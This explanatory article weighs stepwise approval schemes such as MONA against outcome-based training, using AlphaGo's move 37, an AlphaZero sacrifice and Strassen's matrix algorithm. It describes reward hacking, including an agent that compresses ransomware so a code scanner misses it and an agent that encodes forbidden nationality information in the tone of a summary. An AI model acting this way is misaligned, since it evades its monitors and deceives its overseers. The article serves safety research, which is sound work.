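# AI discoveries whose intermediate steps looked wrong, and what step-by-step approval would cost

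## What it means to approve a plan step by step

Stepwise approval is a proposed restriction on advanced AI systems, under which an agent may take only steps that an evaluator judges good before anyone knows how they will turn out. The evaluator can be a person, a group or another AI model, and a step can be anything from a chess move to a day's work. AI safety researchers have worked on the idea since 2014, mostly as a way of doing reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Some of the best results from AI systems went through steps that looked wrong to competent judges at the time, and an agent that needed those judges' approval might never have taken them. How much would be lost depends on whether the discoveries needed those steps.

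The usual alternative is outcome-based training, which rewards the agent for the final result, whatever steps led to it. This works well where the result is easy to specify, as in Go. Most of what people want from a capable AI is harder to specify, so the reward only approximates what the designers want, and a strong optimiser tends to exploit the difference. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it.

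*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical agent that developers train to make money by operating a computer. The agent learns to email ransomware, and a scanner on outgoing code catches it. If the developers then penalise the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, but still reward profit, the agent may keep sending ransomware and learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

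When an agent does something nobody understands and scores well, it may have found a good strategy that people missed, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation in which the reward no longer measures what it should. In Go the rules define the reward perfectly, so only the first explanation is possible. That is why players could come to admire Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which top players at first took for a blunder. Outside games, Farquhar and colleagues argue, we cannot assume that people will be able to tell which explanation is true, or even notice that they need one. In the companion post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the strategies people can evaluate to the ground lit by a spotlight. Much safety research tries to widen the beam. They propose giving the agent no incentive to leave it,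 and accept that this means giving up some very good plans that people can't understand.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the original idea in a 2014 essay, which the alignment wiki Arbital also carried as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an agent called Arthur estimates how an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano acknowledged that such an agent would not be optimal, since an optimal agent may do things whose consequences Hugh would welcome but could not have foreseen. A chess program, for instance, should play good moves even if Hugh doesn't think they are good. The quality of Arthur's decisions is "limited by the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability".

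Christiano's reason for not having Hugh do the work himself was that the hypothetical Hugh, who rates Arthur's choices, can be much more capable than the real one. He can use powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and think for hours about a choice that Arthur makes in a moment. Christiano even allowed him hindsight, which MONA rules out. Hugh can also rate very small decisions, such as how a chess program explores the tree of possible moves, and let those decisions determine the final move. Billions of small, well-judged choices could add up to a system far smarter than Hugh.

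Christiano also thought the failures would be mild. If Hugh is lazy, his agent will be lackadaisical, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal works against its user. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of that cleverness goes unused, which Christiano called a serious problem but one that trial and error could fix. Still, first on his list of big concerns was whether an approval-directed agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, though he was "cautiously optimistic".

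In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for the research organisation Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for AI systems that break a task into pieces people understand, with supervision of each piece of reasoning. One of their examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well, not because they had watched a series of similar telescopes succeed. For long-range forecasting or policy, there may be no outcome data to train on at all, which leaves only the process to reward. Where outcome data does exist, a capable system will eventually game it. But they conceded that training the whole system end to end will almost always do better on any single metric, and that structured systems had already lost to end-to-end ones in vision and language processing.

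OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes the related argument that feedback on each step of a solution encourages reasoning that people endorse, while feedback on the answer alone may reinforce bad reasoning. But feedback on every step doesn't by itself keep an agent to plans its evaluator understands, because ordinary training passes later rewards back to earlier steps. An agent can therefore learn steps that each look fine but together lead to a rewarded outcome that nobody intended.

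Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, describes a recipe that closes this route, and traces it from Christiano through the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky. The AI thinks inside a box, with no internet access and no human contact, and then proposes a step. For a small share of proposals, auditors freeze everything and rate how reasonable the step looks, without carrying it out. Training then adjusts only what the AI did since its previous step ended. Nobody has to follow the thinking inside the box. Five hours of inscrutable brainstorming is allowed, provided the auditors like the proposal that comes out. (Byrnes himself expects the loss of capability to be very large.)

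### The objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it turns the recipe into a formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at each step $t$, the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\Big( r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^{2} r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t} r_{T}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a$ is any action open to the agent there, and $r(s_t,a)$ is the reward for taking that action in that state. "Arg max" picks the action that makes the expression after it largest. The square brackets hold the rewards of all later steps, up to the last step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that are further off. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways events could unfold after the action, given how the world tends to respond and the agent's policy, which is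 its rule for picking later actions. The second term, the expected later reward, allows for long plans because it can lead the agent to choose an action with a poor immediate reward for what that action makes possible later.

MONA takes the second term away and puts a judgement in its place:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\big( r^{I}(s_t,a) + r^{A}(s_t,a) \big)$$

The instantaneous reward $r^{I}$ is what the step earns immediately. The approval reward $r^{A}$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects, made without observing what the step leads to. The formula includes no rewards from later steps, so training gives the agent no reason at step 7 to rig the rewards of step 12. The agent still has a reason to make step 7 look better than it is, and MONA relies on other methods to address that problem. In three small test environments, agents trained with MONA avoided multi-step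 reward hacks that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned.

The paper proves two theorems. If $r^{A}$ equals the value that an optimal policy would go on to earn, the MONA agent is optimal. If $r^{A}$ equals what some expert would go on to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Any loss in performance therefore comes from errors in the evaluator's forecasts, particularly from underrating good steps, and not from looking at one step at a time. Real evaluators forecast much less accurately than the theorems assume. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports short pilot runs in which learned approval avoided hacking but lost most of the useful behaviour, and it treats building a good approval signal as the main open problem.

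### Veto, ranking and whole plans

An evaluator can constrain an agent more or less tightly. Under approval by veto, the form most people have encountered, the agent may take any step the evaluator does not reject. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists, as one design option, an agent that asks the user before a consequential action, such as an expensive purchase. Under approval by ranking, the agent takes the step the evaluator rates highest. Arthur and MONA both work this way. Under whole-plan approval, the evaluator judges a complete plan or a finished result rather than each step.

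A veto is less restrictive than ranking, because a step that seems merely pointless to the evaluator still gets through. It also protects less, because it works only when the evaluator notices something wrong with a step, and the agent with the compressed ransomware has learned to produce steps with nothing noticeably wrong. Under ranking, a step gets extra approval only if the evaluator sees a use for it. An evaluator who sees no use in compressing the code gives it no extra approval, even if they have never considered that compression could hide something. The DeepMind document also discusses a related agent, the "satisficer", which takes the first action whose value passes some threshold. The document predicts a significant loss of performance for this agent, because the threshold limits all of its planning.

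A toy example shows the difference between judging steps and judging plans. Two routes start from a position that the evaluator scores at 5. One drops to 4 and then climbs to 9, while the other rises to 6 and stays there.

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Second route | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose one route scores 4 and then 9, and a second scores 6 and then 6. An evaluator who looks one step ahead compares 4 with 6 and picks the second route. An evaluator who judges the two steps together picks the first, whether they care about the final score (9 against 6) or the sum (13 against 12). The move down to 4 is a temporary setback, a step that lowers the evaluator's score now but makes a larger gain possible later. If the final score is what matters, looking only one step ahead loses 3 points. This loss is the capability cost, the true value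 reached without stepwise approval minus the true value reached with it.

An evaluator can still approve the setback under MONA. If the scores are treated as rewards, an evaluator who foresees the 9 adds it to the immediate 4, gets 13 against 12 for the other route, and approves the step. An evaluator who expects the score to stay at 4 gets 8 and rejects it. People often approve setbacks when they can see the purpose; a chess coach, for example, will approve a queen sacrifice that forces mate. Under a veto, the result depends on which steps the evaluator rejects. Someone who rejects every drop in the score blocks the 4, while someone who rejects only steps that look dangerous allows it, and the agent can then find the 9 by its own foresight.

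Making the steps bigger might rescue the first route. Farquhar and colleagues advise setting the step at the largest unit the evaluator can assess accurately. Judging two moves as one unit would work here, as long as the evaluator believes the forecast of 9 or can measure it once the work is done. Alternatively, the agent could optimise over several steps itself. It would then find the 9 without help, but it would again be using its own foresight, which leaves more room for multi-step reward hacking. Looking further ahead also doesn't always give a better result. In a three-step problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the best plan over two steps turns out very badly on the third.

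### When a discovery depends on a step nobody would approve

The usual anecdote about AI creativity has a machine do something that experts think is wrong, after which the machine proves to be right. This is not yet evidence that stepwise approval would have lost the discovery. A discovery depends on an unapprovable step only if

1. the result is valuable by a test the evaluator accepts;
2. the evaluator would reject some step on the way, even after seeing everything that anyone could show them beforehand; and
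3. no route of approvable steps reaches a result of like value.

A discovery must be valuable, which excludes reward hacks. An agent that doubles its score by blocking a camera has not discovered anything its evaluator wants, even if the trick is surprising.

The phrase "everything that anyone could show them" is broad. Farquhar and colleagues would let the agent explain why its action is a good idea, and would let the evaluator run a forecasting exercise or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. They exclude only the real outcome. A commentator's astonishment in the first minute is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would reject the step. The verdict also depends on who the evaluator is, since a step that a strong amateur would refuse may look fine to a grandmaster, or to a grandmaster with a computer.

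*Strong uncontainability*, another Arbital entry, has an example that tests the limits of this. Someone from the 10th century who was shown the exact blueprint of an air conditioner would not expect it to cool a house, because they do not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor, so the blueprint fails as a single proposal. The entry adds that this judgement holds only without "further background facts". An agent that could teach those facts through small demonstrations, each one sensible to the evaluator, might persuade them. The blueprint would then be approvable, or the demonstrations would make up an approvable route to it. The example does not establish whether the teaching could succeed in the time available.

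The anecdotes leave out the condition about other routes, which is the hardest to check because it concerns paths that nobody took. If someone reaches an equally good result by ordinary steps, the claim that the result depended on the suspect steps is false. Evidence for that claim is harder to get. The best kind is an experiment that repeats the same search with the suspect steps forbidden and gets a worse result. Failing to think of another route is much weaker evidence.

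An unusual step is also not necessarily one the evaluator would reject. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue. Unpredictable moves are therefore normal for a strong agent. Approval becomes a problem only when the evaluator cannot recognise a good move after seeing it, and recognising one is often much easier than inventing it. In the DeepMind document's example, a programmer sees that a proposed software test covers an important corner case, though they would never have thought of writing it. Under ranking, though, the evaluator must prefer the step to the alternatives. If they find it interesting but prefer the obvious alternative, the agent will not take it, even though they have not vetoed it.

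A result that nobody can explain may still come from steps that an evaluator would approve. For example, a program might design a circuit by changing one component at a time, measuring the result and keeping the better version, and no engineer might be able to explain how the finished circuit works. Each step is easy to approve, and the evaluator can test the finished circuit without understanding it. There may be good reasons not to install the circuit in an aircraft, but they concern its use and do not show that the search needed a step the evaluator would have refused. If the program had sometimes kept a worse version on the way to a better one, whether it needed such a step would depend on what counts as a step. An evaluator might well approve the search as a whole but refuse some of the individual changes if asked about them one at a time.

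## Moves in Go and chess that experts took for mistakes

Board games are useful examples because the rules settle who won and stronger programs can later re-examine a move that experts disliked. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Territory is easiest to enclose along the edges, so players care a good deal about how many lines a stone is from the nearest edge. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a paper about language that uses Go as a comparison, describes the professional convention that stones on the third line secure territory and stones on the fourth line project influence towards the middle.

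### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, on 10 March 2016. Just before move 37, Lee had put a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to claim territory there. AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line further from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press an opponent's stone towards the edge. The opponent gets some territory along the edge, while the attacker gets a position facing the centre. A hit further from the edge gives away more territory, and professionals held that a hit on the fifth line gave away too much. Go Magic, a teaching site, writes in *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* that the move seems at first to grant territory instead of limiting it.

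Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank (9 dan) commentating in English, thought someone had relayed AlphaGo's move at P10 wrongly. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written after the second game, he said a "more normal move" would have been P7, which supports Black's stones at the lower right. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a commentator double-checking his screens for a mistake and saying "I think we're seeing an original move". The blogger first took P10 for a beginner's move, since White could reply at Q10 and firm up the whole right side. Lee left his chair while his clock ran, and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying. He played P11 instead of Q10 because he felt he had to defend towards the top of the board. Late in the game, AlphaGo drove him back two rows on the side he had been expected to secure.

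Move 37, the shoulder hit at P10, also gave a purpose to some earlier moves that had looked odd. Kierulf (2016) picks out two of them in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. At move 13 AlphaGo played at the top, when professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15 it played a peep, which threatens to cut between an opponent's stones, much earlier than players usually do. AlphaGo added a stone at move 29, and move 37 then made the whole arrangement work, with ten points of territory there by the end. An evaluator who approved one move at a time could have objected earlier, and an objection at move 13 or 15 might have prevented the position in which move 37 was good.

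### How the program came to choose it

AlphaGo had two kinds of neural network and a search procedure. DeepMind trained the policy network on about thirty million positions from expert games to predict the move a human would play, then improved a version of it through millions of games of self-play. The value network estimated, from a position alone, who would win. The search used both to look ahead. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how this worked in the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui five months before the match. The program runs many simulated continuations from the current position $s$, and each one follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

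$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have played the move so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(s,a)$ is the policy network's estimate of how likely a human expert is to play the move. $N(s,a)$ counts the simulations that have played it, the sum counts all simulations from that position, and $c$ is a constant, which the designers set to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that look natural to humans and that the search has not explored much. Whenever a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has simulated most often.

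Google reported after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. A low human probability makes the search try a move later but doesn't rule it out. At 1 in 10,000, an untried move's bonus is only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations. A move with a 1 in 4 chance starts with a bonus 2,500 times as large, so the search tries it almost immediately. But the popular move's bonus shrinks as its count rises, falling to 0.025 once it has taken 5,000 of the 10,000 simulations. The unlikely move is then worth trying unless the popular one is clearly winning. If its first few simulations go well, its $Q$ rises and the search returns to it.

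*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post, argues that the high value for P10 must have come from the value network, which had learned from self-play, because the fast playouts used a policy trained on human positions. On this account, AlphaGo could easily have missed the move. Another training run might never have explored such moves in self-play, and even the same trained program might not have sampled this one during its search. A human veto would have added another way to lose a move that already depended partly on chance.

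### What the move was worth

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, calls move 37 decisive. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Others gave the move less credit. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37, and the 8-dan professional An Younggil called Lee's reply "exquisite". In the official match diary, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the professional Yoo Changhyuk blames the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime. Lee felt that he had never been leading. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Hassabis says that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was high from the midpoint, when the professional commentators could not tell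 who was ahead.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives an analysis by KataGo, a later open-source Go program, which would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. That is good evidence that P10 was sound, but it doesn't establish how much better P10 was than P7. The loss from a veto is the difference in winning chances between the vetoed move and the best move the evaluator would still allow. That difference can be very small even when the vetoed move is the best on the board.

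Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find move 37 only with great difficulty, if at all, because people were surprised by how far-sighted the move was. They also argue that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was. Their conclusion seems right for an evaluator like Redmond in the first minute after the move, but it is less clear for one who has time and a strong program's analysis, which MONA permits.

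### Not playing a move and not accepting it

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 concerns whether a human would play the move, not how the same human would judge it if someone proposed and explained it. Fan Hui, who had joined the DeepMind team as an adviser after losing to AlphaGo, was watching in Seoul and came to admire the move during the game, although he was certain that humans would not play it. Metz (2016), in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, reports that Fan found the move odd at first and then saw its beauty. Fan called it "not a human move" and later maintained, according to Google Arts & Culture, that it goes against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would ever have played it.

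Fan is an imperfect test case because he knew AlphaGo well, had reason to trust it, and could admire the move without being responsible for it. Someone who had to authorise the move against Lee, with AlphaGo's reputation unproven, might have been more careful. But Fan changed his mind before the result of the game was known, and stepwise approval requires judging a move at that point. Lee also changed his mind about the program. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, he recalls thinking it was "merely a machine" until he saw the move and concluded that it was creative.

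Some players might have accepted the move on taste alone, without any analysis. In emeraldemon's Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one player repeated a rumour that Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves, perhaps this one. Another, Robert Jasiek, replied that the 9-dan professional Takemiya would approve of it, since Takemiya had played reducing moves on the sixth line when building a large centre. Jasiek was only guessing at Takemiya's opinion. Still, whether a move is vetoed can depend on which expert holds the veto, and a panel that needed only one supporter would have rejected fewer moves than one that needed agreement.

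Lee's own play shows that a move's rarity establishes little about its quality. He won the fourth game with move 78, to which Google assigned the same probability as AlphaGo's move 37, 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who vetoed every move below 1 in 1,000 would have forbidden both. A later engine's analysis supported move 37, but according to Go Magic, modern engines can refute Lee's move: AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it and lost because it failed to find the right reply.

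Whether Redmond would have blocked P10 also depends on the form of approval. Under a veto, he would have had to believe the move was bad enough to forbid, and he might well have let it through once he knew that nobody had made a transmission error. Under a ranking, he would only have had to prefer P7. He did call P7 more normal, and an evaluator can find a strange move fascinating and still rank it second.

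Some of AlphaGo's apparent mistakes were easy to explain. The program maximised its probability of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Commentators took its move 167 in the same game for a blatant mistake because it seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An Younggil suggested afterwards that such slack-looking moves were better understood as declarations of victory. An evaluator who counted points would reject them, but might accept them after a one-sentence explanation of the program's objective.

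The analysis of move 37 would have to consist mainly of variations, showing what happens after P10 or P7 and how a strong program rates the resulting positions. This is safe in Go because a simulated game obeys the same rules as a real one. Elsewhere it can bring back the problem that MONA is meant to remove. In a test where an agent had to judge loan applications without using nationality, Farquhar and colleagues tried building the approval signal by letting a fixed copy of the agent finish the task and scoring the result. The agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, and the fixed copy's decisions then depended on it. An evaluator outside a game would therefore need an explanation that makes sense in itself, not just a demonstration that the plan scores well.

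Professionals changed their minds quickly after AlphaGo won. *Language Has Two Parameters* reports that within months players were experimenting with early plays on the fifth line. The world champion Zhou Ruiyang felt that "no move is impossible to play anymore" (Google DeepMind, 2017). An evaluator in 2017 would probably have approved moves that one in 2015 would have refused. However, the professionals revised their view after seeing AlphaGo play such moves and win. If a veto had kept the moves off the board, people would have had to learn the same lesson from analysis, which would probably have taken longer.

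### A sacrifice that took twenty moves to repay

Chess players call giving up material for a later advantage a sacrifice, and they roughly measure it by counting a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Hassabis recalls that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess in hours from the rules alone and then beat Stockfish, the leading conventional engine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) published ten of its wins in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In one of them, AlphaZero, playing White, was a pawn down after 18 moves and had a knight deep in Black's position on h6. Stockfish advanced a pawn to g5, which cut off the bishop protecting the knight. Instead of saving the knight, AlphaZero moved a rook to e1, and Stockfish's king took the knight.

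| Point in the game | White (AlphaZero) | Black (Stockfish) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the king takes the knight | 33 | 34 | −1 |
| After the king takes the knight, move 19 | 30 | 34 | −4 |
| After Black takes another pawn, move 30 | 25 | 30 | −5 |
| After White takes a rook, move 39 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

For twenty moves White stayed four or five points behind in material, except in the middle of exchanges. AlphaZero won at move 56. A judge who counted only material would have had to follow the game 40 half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) before the sacrifice stopped looking like a loss.

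Engines and grandmasters consider more than material when they evaluate a position. After the capture, Black's king stood exposed on h6, while Black's queenside rook and knight were still on their starting squares. The knight first moved at move 36, and the rook never moved before White took it at move 39. A strong player could see much of this at move 19 and would call it compensation for the lost knight, but it was harder to judge whether the compensation was enough. Stockfish went into the line although it examined about 70 million positions a second to AlphaZero's 80,000. Its faster search did not make up for a less accurate evaluation of the positions at the end of the search, though it may also have rated its alternatives poorly.

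An evaluator who vetoes every loss of material would have stopped AlphaZero here, but one who vetoes only moves with no visible compensation might well have let it continue. For centuries, grandmasters have sacrificed pieces for long-term pressure. AlphaZero was unusual in how often and how accurately it did so.

In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce puzzles with a single, surprising solution. They measured how counter-intuitive a solution was using statistics from a chess engine's search, on the idea that a surprising move scores poorly in a shallow search but wins in a deeper one. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for counter-intuitive solutions, uniqueness, variety and realism. This raised the share of counter-intuitive puzzles from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the existing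 puzzles they used for comparison. Human experts rated the results as more creative and counter-intuitive than puzzles from books.

By this definition, whether a move is counter-intuitive depends on how deep the search goes. An evaluator who would veto a move after searching a few half-moves ahead may approve it after searching a few more, so giving the evaluator more computation is a direct way to reduce the number of good moves they reject. It is also encouraging that only about one in fifty puzzles meets the standard, even though people choose puzzles for their tactical surprises. The harm from vetoes may not be equally small, because rejecting a single good move can decide a game.

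### How well an evaluator can judge without looking ahead

A program that plays chess without search gives some idea of how far judgement alone can go. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of the legal moves in each position. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. The program plays whichever legal move the network rates highest, without examining any continuation. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

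This is close to approval by ranking. The program chooses each move by a forecast of its usefulness, without searching ahead, much as an agent would under MONA's formula when the immediate reward is zero. The result is direct evidence that an agent can be very strong while choosing one step at a time, provided the forecast is good. The program can presumably sacrifice a queen if the network has learned to recognise the pattern.

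The forecast, however, came from Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible moves. In a tournament among programs, the network rated 2299 and Stockfish, with a twentieth of a second per position, rated 2706. Under the standard rating formula, this 407-point difference means the network would score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish, whose evaluations it was trained on. An evaluator who vetoed moves on a similar first impression would wrongly reject some of the moves that account for this difference. A human evaluator has one further disadvantage in a field with no equivalent of Stockfish, because nobody can give a person billions of labelled examples there.

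Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, studied something between free search and human judgement. They let a program search but charged it for departing from human play. Suppose $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human plays move $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the value that search assigns to it. The program chooses its own probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise

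$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

The first term is the expected value of its play. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its move probabilities depart from the human ones, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. The solution is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

With a very large $\lambda$ the program imitates people, and with $\lambda$ near zero it plays whatever the search prefers.

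Jacob and colleagues found that, in chess and Go, adding a suitable amount of search to a program that imitates human moves made it play better and predict human moves more accurately. Imitation alone models people's first impressions, but people also look ahead, so some search makes the program more like them. Beyond a certain amount of search, the program gets stronger but less human-like. This suggests that an evaluator who vetoes moves people don't usually play will reject more moves than people themselves would after some thought.

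The formula can also be used to calculate how much better a move like AlphaGo's P10 must be to compete with the obvious alternative. Suppose the alternative has a human probability of 1 in 4 and the rare move 1 in 10,000. For the program to play them equally often, the rare move's value must be higher by $\lambda \ln 2500$, or about $7.8\lambda$. If $Q$ is the probability of winning, the rare move must improve the chance of winning by about 8 percentage points when $\lambda$ is 0.01, and by 39 points when $\lambda$ is 0.05. Almost no quiet opening move could offer a 39-point improvement. A penalty of this kind allows an unpopular move only if it is much better than its rivals, whereas a strict veto on unlikely moves blocks it however good it is.

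### Teaching the evaluator

Teaching evaluators the ideas behind a good move might stop them from rejecting it out of ignorance. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn AlphaZero's ideas. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they looked for a direction that separated positions along a line of play chosen by AlphaZero's search from positions along a worse line.

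They then kept a candidate concept only if it could improve the play of an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that had not yet learned it. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped any concept the human games already contained. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that illustrated it.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve such positions unaided. They then studied examples showing AlphaZero's chosen moves and continuations, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often after the teaching than before, although the improvement varied a good deal. The study tested only four people on few positions each, and because it had no untaught comparison group, practice may account for some of the gain.

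Examples with continuations, without any verbal theory, were enough to help the grandmasters find moves they had previously missed. Expert evaluators would therefore probably drop some of their vetoes after a short course of instruction. This conclusion is limited because the experiment discarded concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn. Those would include the ideas an evaluator is least likely to accept, and the study does not estimate how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on them.

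### When the human objection is right

Superhuman programs make real mistakes as well as apparent ones, which weakens the case against vetoes. After Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 and went on to lose. In the fifth game, Redmond, the commentator who had earlier suspected a transmission error at move 37, thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in the fourth. After AlphaGo won the fifth game, Hassabis wrote that an early move had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. He left both explanations open even though he knew the result and had access to the program and the people who built it.

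Researchers have since found worse errors in stronger programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find positions that KataGo misjudges. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played poorly by ordinary standards. It led KataGo into unusual positions in which the program did not detect that a large group of its stones was in danger. Human experts could learn the approach and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three kinds of defence, and newly trained opponents overcame all of them.

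In such positions, a human veto would improve the play of a program far stronger than the human. A competent player can see that the group needs defending and would object to a move that leaves it to die. But the player must object while the group can still be saved, and the fatal moves may look ordinary because the mistake is playing elsewhere instead of defending. An evaluator who vetoes only strange-looking moves would have blocked AlphaGo's move 37 and allowed the moves that lost KataGo its stones.

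## Faster algorithms for matrix multiplication and sorting

Go players had to estimate what move 37 was worth, and they still disagree. A formula for multiplying matrices is easier to judge, because anyone can expand it and see whether it gives the right answer. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two 2-by-2 matrices $A$ and $B$, the schoolbook method computes each entry of the answer $C$ as a sum of two products:

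$$C_{11}=A_{11}B_{11}+A_{12}B_{21} \qquad C_{12}=A_{11}B_{12}+A_{12}B_{22}$$
$$C_{21}=A_{21}B_{11}+A_{22}B_{21} \qquad C_{22}=A_{21}B_{12}+A_{22}B_{22}$$

That takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that nobody could manage with fewer, as Quanta Magazine (2021) tells the story, and found a way to do it with seven. His products are

$$\begin{aligned}
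M_1&=(A_{11}+A_{22})(B_{11}+B_{22})\\
M_2&=(A_{21}+A_{22})\,B_{11}\\
M_3&=A_{11}\,(B_{12}-B_{22})\\
M_4&=A_{22}\,(B_{21}-B_{11})\\
M_5&=(A_{11}+A_{12})\,B_{22}\\
M_6&=(A_{21}-A_{11})(B_{11}+B_{12})\\
M_7&=(A_{12}-A_{22})(B_{21}+B_{22})
\end{aligned}$$

and the entries of the answer are

$$C_{11}=M_1+M_4-M_5+M_7 \qquad C_{12}=M_3+M_5$$
$$C_{21}=M_2+M_4 \qquad C_{22}=M_1-M_2+M_3+M_6$$

Multiplying out $M_1$ gives $A_{11}B_{11}+A_{11}B_{22}+A_{22}B_{11}+A_{22}B_{22}$. The two middle terms belong in no entry of the answer. In $C_{11}$, $M_5$ cancels the first and $M_4$ cancels the second, and $M_7$ cancels the extra terms that $M_4$ and $M_5$ introduce. $M_2$, $M_3$, $M_4$ and $M_5$ each contain one such stray term too. An evaluator who looked at $M_1$ alone would have good reason to reject it, since half of its terms are useless.

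Rejecting every product that contains stray terms would rule out any saving. A term $A_{ij}B_{kl}$ belongs in the answer only if $j=k$, so a product without stray terms must take its entries of $A$ from a single column and its entries of $B$ from the row with the same number. For 2-by-2 matrices, column 1 and row 1 give four terms, which go to four different entries of $C$, and obtaining them separately takes at least four products. Column 2 and row 2 need another four, for a total of eight. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices, the same argument gives $n^3$, the schoolbook count.

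So if each step is one product, Strassen's result can't be reached through steps the evaluator would approve. But the example fails a different part of the test, which requires that the evaluator would still object after seeing everything available beforehand. Someone who sees all seven products and the four sums can check them in minutes with pencil and paper, and then has no reason to object to $M_1$. The problem arises only if the agent must get each product approved before finding the others.

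Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be applied recursively. The entries can be matrices too, so a large multiplication becomes seven half-sized ones, each of those becomes seven smaller ones, and so on. For $n$-by-$n$ matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as $n^{2.81}$ instead of $n^3$. Additions hardly affect this growth, so researchers count only multiplications.

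### AlphaTensor's game

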